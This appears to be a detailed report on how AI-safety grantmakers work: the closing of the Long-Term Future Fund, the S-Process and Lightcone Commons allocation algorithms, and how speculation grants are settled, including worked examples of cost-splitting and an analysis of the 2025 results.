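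Part of the shortage followed from the fund's own choice to become more independent. Open Philanthropy supplied almost half of the fund's money and employed its chair, Bergal. In 2023 the two organizations agreed to separate, which would give applicants a second funder whose judgement did not depend on the first. Open Philanthropy replaced its direct grants with a temporary offer to add $2 for every $1 from other donors, up to $3.5 million. *EA Funds organisational update* warned that the change would probably leave substantial gaps and force the fund to reject applications that other funders would consider good enough.

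Donors gave enough to use up the whole matching offer. The threshold peaked around September 2023, and by the following spring it was back to roughly its level of early 2023. But the managers raised it for mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a model's internal parts produce its behaviour, because they thought other funders and employers now supported that research.

### Judges with other jobs

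The fund relied on part-time managers by choice as well as necessity. Caleb Parikh explained in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* that it mostly left decisions to people who made grants alongside a main job in research, policy or running an organization. He thinks full-time grantmakers have too little contact with technical research and with the difficulties of building an organization. In his view, they rarely understand a subject deeply unless they worked in it for years beforehand, so they find it hard to back a promising idea that their peers look down on. They also find it hard to change course, because they have made commitments to the community and have to go looking for uncomfortable facts that a researcher would run into anyway.

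Some evaluations show this kind of expertise. Thomas Larsen, a guest manager, assessed an application from four researchers who wanted to extend a method for finding what a model internally represents as true. He argued that the method could help detect a deceptive model but could not fix the problem, because it would fail if developers trained the model against it. He still recommended the $167,480 grant, partly because the original method's author spoke highly of the team.

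In other cases the managers relied on someone else's expertise. Habryka recommended $100,000 for Vanessa Kosoy's mathematical work on alignment although he had read little of it and had found nobody who could explain it to him simply. He based the recommendation on references and her comments in other discussions. A well-informed full-time grantmaker could have done the same. An active researcher may have a better idea of whose opinion to ask for, which is useful but less than the design was meant to provide.

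The main drawback was that the managers had little time. *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* puts their work at 3 to 10 hours a week, and Bergal added that many did less than the 5 hours the fund asked for. The fund had nine managers in mid-2023. At 5 hours a week each, they would have had about 2,300 hours a year, or a little over two and a half hours for each of the 878 applications in the year to March 2023. That time would have had to cover reading, references, interviews, discussion and, for accepted projects, the details of the grant.

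The time pressure also weakened the discussion that a committee is supposed to provide. Bergal described a change from a "lively epistemic forum" to a "solitary grantmaking machine". Managers kept leaving to focus on their main jobs, and each replacement took more of her time until they learned the work.

A former manager who replied to Bergal thought the lack of time also affected who got money. Busy managers relied on their own networks and other people's impressions, so they easily funded applicants from the effective altruism and rationalist communities and were likely to miss good ones from elsewhere. New organizations with large budgets take longer to evaluate, so managers tended to fund individuals instead or rely on Open Philanthropy's opinion. This is one insider's impression, but it is a serious criticism of a fund with an application form open to anyone, since people without connections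 in the field benefit most from such a form.

The former manager suggested hiring people with more time and less expertise. Bergal, who had tried lowering the standard for new managers, was not convinced. Weaker evaluators sometimes wanted to reject an application that she thought was very good, or missed a reason why a grant might do harm. She could not tell from their summaries when this had happened, so she read the applications herself and became even more of a bottleneck. SoGive reported better results from a grants programme in which junior staff did most of the work and experts advised at important moments. But that programme had only 26 applicants, and Parikh doubted that its methods would work for about 1,000.

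Bergal also mentioned turning the fund into a group of independent regrantors, but she expected that it would then miss many good applications from people whom no regrantor knew. Regranting and managing a fund attract different people, since a regrantor can wait for a project they love while a fund manager has to work through whatever applications arrive. Adam Gleave, for example, left the fund and later became a regrantor at Manifund.

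By spring 2024 the fund had advertised for a full-time chair, and Linchuan Zhang had joined EA Funds full-time to work mainly on this fund. Parikh accepts that dedicated staff help greatly with processing small grants and working with the people who pay them out. But he argues that spending billions of dollars well depends less on evaluators' hours than on noticing important ideas that others underrate. He may be right about billions, but the Long-Term Future Fund was distributing a few million dollars in hundreds of small grants, and according to Bergal its managers' hours were the bottleneck.

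### Why the managers closed it

The fund still had about $3.7 million when its managers announced their decision to close it in August 2026. That was nearly four times its reserves in July 2023, so running out of money was not the reason it closed.

Parikh gave his own reasons and said that other managers might disagree with some of them. He said that he and his colleagues had found better uses for their time, often in related work, such as Habryka's Lightcone Commons. They were also less needed than in 2017, because other funders had set up large programmes for technical research, policy work and career changes. An earlier appeal for donations to the fund, however, said that a complete replacement was unlikely soon, because proposed alternatives often closed quickly or did less than planned.

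His other reason was that unusual grants were difficult to make inside a larger charity. By 2026 EA Funds belonged to the Centre for Effective Altruism, which also runs conferences and an online forum. The centre could easily accommodate most of the fund's grants. But many of the grants that most excited Parikh went to individuals or companies, or supported work close to policy and advocacy, and these accounted for a disproportionate share of the time and risk.

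A charity legally has to spend its money for the public benefit. This is fairly easy to show when it pays a university to do research, but harder when it pays one person to think and read for six months, because there may be no institution to supervise the work and no agreed product at the end. A grant to a company may also enrich its owners, and American charities can do only limited lobbying. In late 2021, the fund recommended that private donors pay for two grants instead of paying for them itself. These were $50,000 for John Wentworth's general research and $60,000 for Peter Hartree's independent study. Bergal and colleagues explained that it can be hard to prove that independent study benefits the public.

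Reputational risk works in a similar way. If a $40,000 grant causes a scandal, the Centre for Effective Altruism can lose far more than $40,000, because its other programmes suffer too. The centre therefore has good reason to be more cautious than a donor who cares only about the project. Parikh called this a reasonable trade for the centre, but he did not want to make it himself. He noticed that he had begun to adjust which grants he would consider to suit what the centre could easily handle. Outsiders would have trouble seeing this effect, because a manager who avoids a whole class of proposals leaves no record of rejecting them for legal reasons.

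### Dividing the balance

The managers decided to close the fund instead of handing over its name, because they thought its record mostly reflected the judgement of particular people. For the same reason, they kept control of most of the remaining money. Up to three-quarters, about $2.8 million, would go to existing applicants and similar projects, mainly through the first round of Lightcone Commons. The other quarter, about $0.9 million, would go to the new Transformative AI Fund. Almost all the applications that the fund had permission to share moved to Lightcone Commons, so those applicants did not need to apply again.

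This arrangement created a conflict of interest, since Habryka was a manager of the old fund and had founded the platform that would receive most of its money. Lightcone waived its 5 per cent fee, which would have come to about $140,000 if the whole $2.8 million had gone through the platform. A reader of the announcement welcomed the waiver but pointed out that the larger conflict was in choosing the recipients, many of whom would be friends or former colleagues of the people deciding. The reader thought this was inevitable in such a small field and acceptable if everyone acknowledged it. The same conflict would have existed if the managers had spent the money themselves.

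### The Transformative AI Fund

The new fund has a full-time head, Lowe Lundin, who previously led AI grantmaking at the Astralis Foundation. When it opened, EA Funds was hiring a full-time programme officer to work with him, and Parikh agreed to serve as an adviser. EA Funds hopes to repeat the growth of its Animal Welfare Fund, which it attributes mainly to a full-time leader who hired a strong team. That example shows full-time staff can plan and raise money, but it is weaker evidence that they choose better grants.

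Like its predecessor, the fund is always open to applications. It typically gives $10,000 to $150,000 and rarely more than $300,000, according to EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund*. The initial $1 million or so would pay for about 24 grants of the old fund's average size, or 6 or 7 at the top of the new fund's usual range, so the fund has to raise more money soon to replace the old one.

The *Transformative AI Fund* will probably also face the legal limits that troubled Parikh, because the Centre for Effective Altruism hosts it too. He described his dissatisfaction as a personal preference that the new fund does not share, and said that unusual grants remain within its scope and that staff were working on smoother procedures. Those procedures can save time on an awkward grant, but they cannot change what the law allows a charity to support or how much a scandal could harm the centre.

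EA Funds has promised quarterly reports with breakdowns by subject and grant size, explanations of representative grants, and figures for how quickly applicants get an answer. The first is due before the end of 2026.

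## How the S-Process, Lightspeed Grants and Lightcone Commons combine evaluators' judgements

The Survival and Flourishing Fund, Lightspeed Grants and Lightcone Commons have all used the S-Process, which in effect gives each evaluator a separate budget. Software works out what each evaluator would fund and how to split the cost when several want the same project. The Long-Term Future Fund instead averaged its managers' scores, so one manager's serious doubts could block a project that another strongly favored.

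The S in S-Process stands for "simulation". The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) chose the name because evaluators and funders can try out many ways of dividing the money before anyone pays. A funder can see, for instance, which organizations would gain if it moved $500,000 from one evaluator to another.

### From a curve to a grant

In the fund's 2021 round, Jaan Tallinn chose the evaluators partly at random from a list of people he respected, with differing views and a mix of newcomers and veterans. They looked through the applications and declared their conflicts of interest. An evaluator with a conflict involving an organization could answer questions about it but could not give it money.

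For each application, the evaluator then drew a marginal value function, a curve showing how much good the next dollar would do, given what the applicant already had. In the software, the evaluator set the value of the first dollar, the amount beyond which more money would be useless, and how the curve bent in between.

Suppose an evaluator thinks that the first dollar to a small research group would do 10 units of good, and that money beyond $200,000 would do none. On a straight line between those points, the group's hundred-thousandth dollar is worth 5 units. If the evaluator's budget runs out when the best remaining use of a dollar is also worth 5, the group gets $100,000. In general, if the first dollar is worth v, the last useful dollar is L and the budget runs out at a value of c, a straight line gives a grant of

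x = L × (1 − c/v)

The grant therefore rises in proportion to L, the amount the evaluator believes the group can use. If the group persuades the evaluator that it could use $400,000, it gets $200,000, even though the evaluator's opinion of its work hasn't improved. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI who has evaluated applications in four of the fund's rounds, noticed this in 2021 and listed asking for a lot of money among the things that get an applicant funded, though he disliked the incentive. Evaluators could adjust their curves to compensate, but he thought they didn't come close to correcting for it fully.

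The evaluators met several times to discuss the disagreements most likely to affect grants, and kept revising their curves until the last meeting. The funders then decided how much money each evaluator would direct. In 2021, the largest amount was about twice the smallest.

The software allotted the money by rotating through the evaluators. At each turn, it gave $1,000 to the applicant with the highest remaining value on that evaluator's curves. Evaluators could also advise the funders to save money for a later round by giving it to an imaginary organization called "hold".

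The software compares each evaluator's curves only with that evaluator's other curves. An evaluator who multiplied every value by ten would direct the same grants, so evaluators gain nothing by rating everything highly.

### One enthusiast is enough

In the S-Process, an evaluator who loves a project can fund it even if a colleague expects it to do harm. The colleague can only refuse to contribute and try to change the evaluator's mind. This exposes the S-Process, like regranting, to the unilateralist's curse. However, sceptics can speak at the meetings before any money moves, and funders can cut the budget of an evaluator whose judgement they doubt.

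The 2021 round is poor evidence that letting one enthusiast decide helps unusual projects, though it should in theory. Most of the $9.6 million went to organizations that openly identified with effective altruism, although the fund has no formal tie to that movement. Mowshowitz thought reputations and relationships within the movement had strongly influenced the evaluators. There was also more money than any single evaluator would have spent, so an applicant mainly had to seem competent, trustworthy and better than nothing.

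By 2026 the situation had reversed, and Mowshowitz would gladly have directed far more money than the round had available. When money is short, evaluators have to choose between good projects, so mistakes in their curves matter much more.

### Splitting the bill

Charitable donors often do better by waiting to fund a project, since somebody else may pay for it and leave their money free for other things. Investors have a reason to fund promising companies early, because early money buys a larger share. Lightcone Commons lists donors' incentive to wait as one of the problems it was set up to solve.

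Lightspeed's software first let every evaluator spend as if nobody else were giving, then refunded the duplicated money. Suppose two evaluators have $100,000 each, and both give $60,000 to project X. One gives the remaining $40,000 to Y and the other gives it to Z. X should receive $60,000 only once, so each evaluator pays half and gets $30,000 back to spend on their next choice. If they both choose the same project again, each gets back $15,000. The software repeats the calculation until the refunds are negligible.

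Lightcone Commons splits costs between funders in proportion to their budgets. Suppose funder A is giving away $600,000 in a round and funder B $300,000. A wants a project to have up to $100,000, and B wants it to have up to $150,000.

| Part of the grant | Funder A pays | Funder B pays |
|---|---|---|
| First $100,000 | $66,667 | $33,333 |
| Last $50,000 | $0 | $50,000 |
| Total | $66,667 | $83,333 |

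A and B each pay one-ninth of their budget toward the part they both want to fund. B alone pays the last $50,000, because only B thinks the project should have it. If they had split the shared part equally, as Lightspeed's evaluators did, A would have paid $50,000 in total and B $100,000. With no rule, each might have waited for the other to pay, or each might have paid the full amount it thought the project should have, giving the project $100,000 more than even B wanted.

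The rule still leaves funders an incentive to let others pay. If A left the project off its list, B would pay the whole $150,000. The project would lose nothing, and A would have $66,667 more for its other favourites. A could also make half of its donations outside the round, which would cut its share of the first $100,000 from two-thirds to half.

The main protection against gaming is that participants can see what the others are doing. Evaluators' lists are visible to all funders and evaluators by default, and funders can simulate how the cost would be split. Mowshowitz thinks people could game the system, but not without making it obvious. His argument is more convincing in the case of someone who leaves a popular project off a list than someone who quietly gives money elsewhere. Lightcone Commons describes the algorithm as imperfect but "good enough".

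Splitting a grant also affects what a donation achieves. If A would have paid the whole of the first $100,000 alone, B's $33,333 frees that much of A's money for other uses, and the project gets nothing extra. To increase the project's total, B has to keep giving after A stops, as B does with the last $50,000.

### Lightspeed Grants in 2023

Lightspeed Grants offered $5 million in the summer of 2023, and its organizers expected the application form to take one or two hours. The program received about 600 requests totaling about $150 million, or $350 million counting the largest sum each applicant named.

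Oliver Habryka, who ran the programme and was one of the evaluators, identified $15 million to $20 million of grants that met the standard he had used at the Long-Term Future Fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The low end of that range was three times the announced budget. He guessed that with more time he could have found another $5 million to $10 million. These figures reflect only his judgement, and the other evaluators would have drawn up different lists.

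The organizers raised more money after sending out decisions, and reversed some of their rejections. In the end they distributed about $10 million, twice what they had announced and about 7 per cent of what applicants had asked for.

Lightspeed never held a second round. Habryka later said that the first had taken about eight months of staff time, a substantial part of it his own, and that the five evaluators had received $20,000 each. He estimated that Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit behind the programme, would need about $500,000 a year to continue. Open Philanthropy had told Lightcone that it would fund only the work on LessWrong, and that support soon ended too. FTX, by then bankrupt, was also suing Lightcone, which made it awkward for Lightcone to distribute millions of dollars.

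Lightspeed had found donors for the grants but not for the staff who organized the round. The evaluators' fees were not the main obstacle, since they came to only 1 per cent of the money distributed.

### Two hundred applications in thirty hours

The Survival and Flourishing Fund kept running its own rounds. In 2026 its main track had six evaluators, including Shapira, and its two special tracks had three each (Shapira, 2026, *URGENT — Someone Is Funding YOU To Help Lower P(Doom) Right Now!*). The freedom track was for work against concentrations of authority, and the fairness track was for using AI to empower people with little power. These divisions may not have mattered much in practice, because the fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) noted that evaluators had often crossed the boundaries between tracks the year before.

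The fund told the 2026 evaluators to expect about 30 hours of work. One main-track evaluator wrote in *SFF is very suboptimal* (2026), published before the funders had decided on the grants, that the required tasks alone took him much longer. One task was to spend a total of an hour glancing at every application and rating their interest in it from 0 to 4. With about 200 applications, that allowed 18 seconds for each.

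Evaluators also had to enter an opinion on at least 50 applications. If they had spent the other 29 hours only on this, with no meetings, they would have had about 35 minutes for each. The critic thinks he did not read any application in full, and he wrote that evaluators often relied on AI summaries. He also complained that the software was full of bugs and sometimes deleted his notes.

His criticism of the curves is more serious, because the S-Process depends on them. He believed several evaluators had entered curves that did not represent their views. For example, one experienced evaluator's curves implied that no applicant could make good use of more than $1.7 million. After the critic objected, the evaluator changed some of them. A mistake like this can greatly reduce a large grant. Suppose an organization could use up to $5 million, the value of each additional dollar falls in a straight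 line to zero at that limit, and the evaluator's budget runs out when the next dollar is worth half as much as the first. The organization should get $2.5 million, but if the evaluator's curve reaches zero at $1.7 million, it gets $850,000.

Another evaluator from the same round replied that he might be the person in the example and that his figures made more sense in context, but he agreed with the rest of the criticism.

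The critic expected even more confusion over matching pledges, which are promises to add to what other donors give. The fund explained the details to evaluators only at the end, and he suspected that many would keep the software's default settings.

He also argued that evaluators paid too little attention to other sources of money. Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, fully funds some AI safety organizations and is often happy for other donors to skip them and support projects it will not fund. An evaluator who ignores this may direct $500,000 to an organization that would have received the money anyway. The critic thought the fund might also be badly prepared for adverse selection, in which a funder's applicants tend to include a disproportionate share of projects that better-informed funders turned down.

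Even so, he called the fund substantially net-positive. He guessed that its grants did more than half as much good as a better system could do with the same budget. He based this guess on earlier rounds and on how the process works, and nobody has compared the S-Process with another method on the same applications.

The head of SFC, the organization that runs the fund, replied with several corrections:

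- The critic had blamed AI for confusing names on the applications, but staff had assigned them by hand.
- Evaluators had divided up the applications among themselves, using a tool in the software.
- SFC did interview its users, which the critic had doubted.
- A bug that had made the skimming task impossible to complete affected three applications, and staff fixed it within a day of hearing about it.

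The reply largely confirmed the complaint about lost notes. The software records every edit, and staff found that one of the critic's notes had gone back to an earlier version and three had been cut short. They offered to send him the missing text.

The reply also attributed some of the extra work to a rise in applications. Evaluators had to skim about 80 more in 2026 than in 2025, when there were about 120, while the rest of the required work stayed the same. The critic wanted a shorter application form, but the organizer expected that to bring in more careless applications, which would take evaluators' attention away from careful ones. Lightspeed received 600 requests in a month, which suggests the risk is real.

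These corrections make the organizers look more careful than the critic suggested, but do not address his claim that evaluators misunderstood their own curves. Such a misunderstanding would affect the grants more directly than a badly named file.

Mowshowitz evaluated applications in the same round and viewed it more favourably. He found the tools better than in earlier years, partly because of AI, and the applicants much stronger. But he accepted the critic's specific complaints, and his account of the workload was just as bad. He regularly spends more than 30 hours on a round, sometimes several times that. In 2026 he already knew many of the applicants and still felt short of time. He thought nobody could keep more than 200 applications in mind at once and the process was "clearly breaking down".

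Three of the round's 12 evaluators therefore publicly agreed on the main problem. People with complaints are more likely to write about a process, so the other nine may have found it easier. But Mowshowitz had little reason to exaggerate, since he still supports the S-Process and wants more donors to use it.

### Lightcone Commons

The critic hoped the fund's donors would move to a system Habryka was about to launch, if it turned out to be better. That system, Lightcone Commons, opened in July 2026 with plans for a round every three months.

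Its evaluators enter which project they would fund first and up to what amount, then which they would fund next, and so on. They don't need to quantify the good each dollar does, because the algorithm uses only the order of each evaluator's options. They still have to judge when more money for their favourite becomes less useful than the first dollar to another project, and the $1.7 million limit was an error in that judgement.

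Funders can rank projects themselves or rank evaluators in the same way. For example, a funder might allocate its first $400,000 on the recommendations of the evaluator it trusts most, then divide the rest between that evaluator and a second one. If two funders follow the same evaluator, they split the cost of the grants that evaluator recommends in proportion to their budgets.

*Lightcone Commons* estimates that a funder who brings a trusted evaluator could decide in two or three hours. A funder who has to get to know the evaluators should allow about 10 hours, and one who wants to choose projects directly should allow about 50. Funders can leave any time before the end. Once they approve the final allocation, they have two months to pay, and Lightcone bars anyone who doesn't from all later rounds.

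#### Less reading, more screening

Evaluators no longer have to look at every application or attend meetings. They can keep to subjects they know, and Mowshowitz planned to ignore most applications outside his main interests. This reduces the worst of the overload, although Lightcone still expects a new evaluator to work at least 40 to 50 hours, and another 20 to 30 each quarter.

The drawback is that some applications may not interest any evaluator enough to read them closely. Lightcone's staff read each application when it arrives, sort it by subject and rate it from one to five stars. They also add a score from Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text. A reader of the launch announcement asked whether these ratings would steer money towards the staff's preferences. They could, because busy evaluators are likely to start with the applications with the most stars. The Survival and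 Flourishing Fund's rules required evaluators to at least glance at those with the fewest stars.

Besides the Long-Term Future Fund's applications, Lightcone imported recent ones from Manifund and grantmaking.ai, and evaluators can recommend projects that never applied. Some applicants may meet the same judges again, because the seven evaluators confirmed at the launch included Habryka and Caleb Parikh from the Long-Term Future Fund, and Mowshowitz, who had just finished judging for the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Two others, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, both came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Funders can add their own evaluators.

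#### Fees and vetoes

Lightcone Commons charges funders 5 per cent on top of their grants. The platform keeps 3 per cent and the evaluators receive 2 per cent of the money they direct. On $20 million, roughly what Habryka expected for the first round, the platform's share would be $600,000 before discounts for large funders, more than the $500,000 he had wanted for a year of Lightspeed. The fees could therefore solve the problem that ended Lightspeed, as long as donors keep giving through the platform.

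The evaluators' share would be up to $400,000 on the same amount. Paying them by the dollar rewards people whom funders trust, but it also gives them a reason to favor granting money now, since an evaluator who advises a funder to wait for better projects loses the fee on the money the funder holds back.

No evaluator or funder can block another's grant. Habryka wants people who strongly disagree with each other to use the platform and share costs where their views overlap. Lightcone can refuse to handle a payment through its own charity or company, but the funder can still pay the recipient directly. As in the original S-Process, an opponent of a project can only argue against it and leave it off their list. With more funders and no compulsory meetings, a sceptic may find it harder to reach the people who are about to pay.

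#### The first round

Habryka expected the funders to give $15 million to $25 million in the first round. His provisional list at the launch added up to about $24 million, mostly from a few large donors:

| Funder | Amount |
|---|---|
| Jaan Tallinn | $10 million, if others gave $10 million |
| Dustin Moskovitz | About $5 million |
| Two anonymous donors | At least $5 million together |
| Long-Term Future Fund | About $2 million |
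| AI Risk Mitigation Fund | About $2 million |
| Two smaller donors | About $300,000 together |

Tallinn's condition encouraged others to join but also made the round fragile. The other funders were giving about $14.3 million at the amounts listed. If Moskovitz had withdrawn, that total would have fallen to about $9.3 million, and the round could also have lost Tallinn's $10 million. Parikh's position was unusual because he was an evaluator and also headed both of the funds on the list.

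By mid-November the funders had settled the first round's grants, and Lightcone Commons had posted a report on the results. Lightcone Commons' *Apply* explains that each funder can choose whether to publish their grants. Evaluators can also choose whether to publish their funding orders and the portion of each recommendation that the funders covered.

Lightcone has since added a way to apply through a fund for a particular subject. Applicants can use Lightcone Commons' *Apply via the Epistemics Fund* page to apply to a fund sponsored by the nonprofit Ought, and their applications also enter the ordinary round. At the launch, Habryka had said he did not want special tracks like those of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, because a neutral platform should not choose the subjects. Funders could still advertise for the kinds of projects they wanted, as the Epistemics Fund does.

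Donors outside the platform depend on what the evaluators choose to share. Mowshowitz turned his work for the Survival and Flourishing Fund into public guides to nonprofits in 2024 and 2025, and had planned another for 2026. In *Giving Tuesday* (2026), published at the start of December, he wrote that he had lacked the time to update the guide and would instead discuss Lightcone Commons and some of his top choices.

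## How speculation grants pay first and are judged later

An S-Process round takes months, so the Survival and Flourishing Fund lets its roughly 40 speculators make grants in the meantime. Each can approve a grant alone, as a Manifund regrantor can, but the evaluators in the next full round then judge the speculator's grant, and the speculator's budget rises or falls depending on their judgment.

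### From approval to deduction

Applicants who want money quickly must still complete the full application, because the evaluators will need it when they judge the grant. Speculators read the requests and can contact applicants, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund expects speculators to tell one another what they decide. Most grantees receive Jaan Tallinn's money through a donor-advised fund, an account at a charity from which a donor recommends grants. SFC, which operates the Survival and Flourishing Fund, handles some of the other grants, such as those to companies.

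The fund later deducts the speculation grant from whatever the full round recommends. If an organization has already received Y and the evaluators recommend a total of Z, then

further payment = max(0, Z − Y)

Suppose a group has a speculation grant of $50,000. If the evaluators recommend $200,000, the group receives another $150,000. If they recommend $30,000, it receives nothing more but keeps the $50,000, and the fund does not deduct the extra $20,000 in later rounds. The group ends up with whichever amount is larger, but a poor evaluation can hurt its reputation and the speculator's.

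Letting speculators go first costs Tallinn only the excess, which is $20,000 in the second case. In 2023 the Survival and Flourishing Fund also applied this accounting across programmes. When Lightspeed's evaluators recommended money for an organization that already had a speculation grant, the fund counted the earlier grant towards their recommendation.

### How the impact future settles

A speculator's budget is a spreadsheet entry that records how far the fund plans to follow that person's advice. The budget isn't binding, and the speculator never holds any money. When a speculator approves a grant, the fund subtracts the amount from the budget and records an impact future, which settles after the next full round.

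To value a speculation grant, the software reruns the round with Tallinn as the only funder and without the option of holding money back. It sets the value of the best dollar he grants at $1 and expresses the value of every other dollar as a fraction of that. For a speculation grant of $50,000, it adds up the value of the first $50,000 allotted to the organization. The Survival and Flourishing Fund measures the result in "first dollars". A total of $33,000 means the average dollar of the grant was worth about two-thirds as much as the best dollar in the round.

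Tallinn also chooses a settlement budget, S, to divide among all the speculation grants under review. If those grants are worth F first dollars altogether, and one of them is worth f, then

multiplier = S ÷ F

new budget = old budget − grant + (multiplier × f)

The fund's example is a speculator called Alice, who has $200,000 and approves $50,000 for the imaginary Beta Institute. The evaluators' curves put the grant at $33,000 in first dollars, and the multiplier is 3. Alice gets back $99,000, so her new budget is $200,000 − $50,000 + $99,000 = $249,000. With the same multiplier, other verdicts would have left her with these budgets:

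| Value of the $50,000 grant in first dollars | Amount returned | Alice's new budget |
|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | $150,000 | $300,000 |
| $33,000 | $99,000 | $249,000 |
| $16,667 | $50,000 | $200,000 |
| $0 | $0 | $150,000 |

Alice breaks even if her grant is worth a third as much per dollar as the best money in the round. If the grant is worthless, she loses only the $50,000 she staked. At this multiplier, she could make three equal grants, have two judged worthless, and still have her original budget if the third was as good per dollar as the best money in the round.

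### What makes a budget grow

The multiplier of 3 is only an illustration, and how lenient it is depends on the quality of all the speculators' grants. Suppose speculators approve $8 million and the evaluators value it at $4 million in first dollars. If Tallinn sets the settlement budget at $8 million, the multiplier is 2, and a speculator breaks even when each dollar granted is worth half as much as the round's best dollar. That is also the average for all the speculation grants, so budget moves from speculators who chose worse than average to those who chose better. If he sets it at $12 million, the multiplier is 3 and the programme grows by $4 million, so even a somewhat below-average speculator can gain.

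The average budget grew from about $200,000 in 2022 to about $500,000 in 2025. Settlements may have produced much of this growth, but Tallinn may also have given newer speculators larger starting budgets.

The formula rewards speculators for agreeing with the evaluators. The evaluators judge a project within months, usually before the research has had time to succeed or fail, so an impact future settles on a forecast of impact. A speculator who expects the evaluators to be wrong can still back the project and accept the loss. A speculator with the usual budget of $400,000 could make eight $50,000 grants that the evaluators considered worthless before running out.

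Speculators also do better by giving small amounts to many organizations. Suppose the first dollar to an organization is as valuable as any in the round, and the value of each further dollar falls in a straight line to zero at $500,000. The first $50,000 would average 95% of the first dollar's value, for a total of $47,500, while the first $400,000 would average 60%, for a total of $240,000. A speculator with $400,000 who knows eight such organizations would earn more by giving $50,000 to each than by giving everything to one.

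The formula also doesn't account for whether the organization needed the money early. A $20,000 grant to a famous charity that was certain to do well in the round increases the speculator's budget as much as one that kept an unknown researcher from taking another job. Because of the deduction, the famous charity gets money sooner but receives the same total.

### The 2025 round as a test

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's published results for 2025 show how often the evaluators recommended at least as much as speculators had already given. Of the 88 entries in the table, 82 had speculation grants, totaling about $7.67 million. Some of these amounts probably combine grants from several speculators, since the largest, $520,000, is more than one speculator typically has to give.

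In 72 cases the evaluators recommended more than the speculators had given, and in three cases exactly the same amount. The other seven organizations had received more than the evaluators recommended:

| Organization | Speculation grants | Recommendation | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical Metaphysics Institute | $235,000 | $85,000 | $150,000 |
| Center for AI Safety | $433,911 | $289,000 | $144,911 |
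| Secure AI Project | $520,000 | $383,000 | $137,000 |
| The Vitalism Charity Project | $340,000 | $220,000 | $120,000 |
| Macrostrategy Research Initiative | $80,000 | $60,000 | $20,000 |
| Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters | $40,000 | $30,000 | $10,000 |
| James Payor | $210,000 | $202,000 | $8,000 |
| Total | $1,858,911 | $1,269,000 | $589,911 |

The excess came to 7.7 per cent of the speculation grants in the table. On these figures, Tallinn paid about $590,000 more than if he had waited for the evaluators, in return for committing $7.67 million early. When the fund announced the results, about $50,000 of that money was still pending, and $880,000 had become part of matching pledges, which the fund pays only when the organization raises money from other donors.

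Organizations that had received large grants were much more likely to have received too much by the evaluators' standard. This was true of five of the 15 organizations that had received $200,000 or more, but only two of the 67 that had received less. Small grants meet this standard easily, because any recommendation above $20,000 is enough to justify a $20,000 grant. Half of the 82 organizations had received $40,000 or less.

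Speculators could recover their spending even when their grants exceeded the evaluators' recommendation. The evaluators recommended only $85,000 for the Mathematical Metaphysics Institute, which had received $235,000 in speculation grants. If the settlement counts only recommended dollars and each was as good as the best in the round, a multiplier of 3 would return $255,000, slightly more than the speculators had spent. A return that high is unlikely, because at most organizations the last dollar of $85,000 would do less good than the first. Still, the size of the excess is a poor guide to how speculators' budgets changed, and the table does not list the settlements.

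### The organizations missing from the list

The evaluators still recommended funding for all seven organizations with an excess. The worst speculation grants would be those to organizations for which the evaluators recommended nothing, and the table lists no such organizations.

Some applicants with speculation grants are probably missing from the table. The evaluators had about 120 applications in 2025, according to the head of SFC in his reply to *SFF is very suboptimal*, and about 32 of those are not in the table. According to the fund's 2026 rules, more than 95 per cent of applications in past rounds had speculation grants. At that rate, about 30 of the missing applicants would have had one. Some may have withdrawn, and others may have received recommendations that the fund had not yet published, since it described its list as covering "most" recommendations.

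The fund's totals also leave out any grants speculators may have made to applicants who then received no recommendation. Its subtotals for speculation grants add up to $7.67 million, the same as the entries in the table, and those seven organizations account for all of the excess it reports.

Because of this omission, the excess is probably more than 7.7 per cent of all the money, and it could be considerably more. If 30 unlisted applicants each received $10,000, the smallest speculation grant in the table, the excess would be about 11 per cent. It would be about 20 per cent if each received $40,000, the median for the listed organizations, and nearly a third if each received the listed average of about $94,000. Speculators might reasonably have given less to applicants they were unsure about, which makes the lower figures more likely.

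Agreement with the evaluators also doesn't guarantee that a speculator was right. The evaluators are short of time, and Mowshowitz (2025) wrote in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* that he had to rely heavily on rules of thumb in the 2024 and 2025 rounds. A speculator who spent a full day on one organization may have understood it better than the evaluators who later judged the grant.

The evaluators also did not have to agree for an organization to receive a recommendation. In 2025 the fund marked two recommendations as controversial because at least one evaluator wanted to disown them publicly. Both organizations had speculation grants, and both passed the test. One was the company Ovelle Bio, which had received $305,000 early and ended with a recommendation of $667,000, despite public objections from at least two evaluators. The fund also ran a simulated evaluator that averaged everyone's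 curves. It directed $3.58 million and supported only 28 of the 82 organizations with speculation grants. It would have supported more of them with more money, but many of the other 54 clearly depended on strong support from a few evaluators.

### Speculators who judge one another

At least five of the 12 evaluators in 2025 were also speculators: Bálint Gyevnár, Irene Solaiman, Nate Soares, Nell Watson and Zvi Mowshowitz. The overlap may be larger, because three evaluators stayed anonymous and the fund's list of speculators includes only 18 of about 40.

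The overlap was greatest in the two special tracks. Gyevnár and Solaiman were two of the three evaluators for the fairness track, and Watson and Mowshowitz were two of the three for the freedom track. The overlap for 2026 is less clear. The blogger Scott Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 428* that he would help evaluate that year's applications, but the published list, which dates from February 2025, includes neither him nor Shapira.

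The fund has a recusal rule to stop people from evaluating their own grants. When the software settles Alice's impact future, it removes any valuations she entered as an evaluator, so only the other evaluators' valuations determine how much her grant returns to her budget.

As the fund describes it, the rule covers only the settlement. Alice can still recommend more money for an organization she supported as a speculator, and in the S-Process one enthusiastic evaluator may be enough to get it a grant. This weakens the 2025 comparison, because some of the 72 organizations that passed may owe part of their recommendation to the person who approved their speculation grant. The fund doesn't say which speculator supported which organization, so outsiders can't count these cases.

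Recusal also leaves a small incentive to mark down other speculators' grants. Suppose Alice's and Bob's grants are each worth $30,000 in first dollars and share a settlement budget of $120,000, so each speculator gets $60,000. If Alice, as an evaluator, helps reduce the value of Bob's grant to $20,000, she gets $72,000 and he gets $48,000. In a round with 80 or more speculation grants, she would have to mark down many of them to gain much, and there is no sign that anyone has tried. A more ordinary problem is that speculators hear about one another's decisions, so an evaluator who is also a speculator may already know that a respected colleague has backed an applicant.

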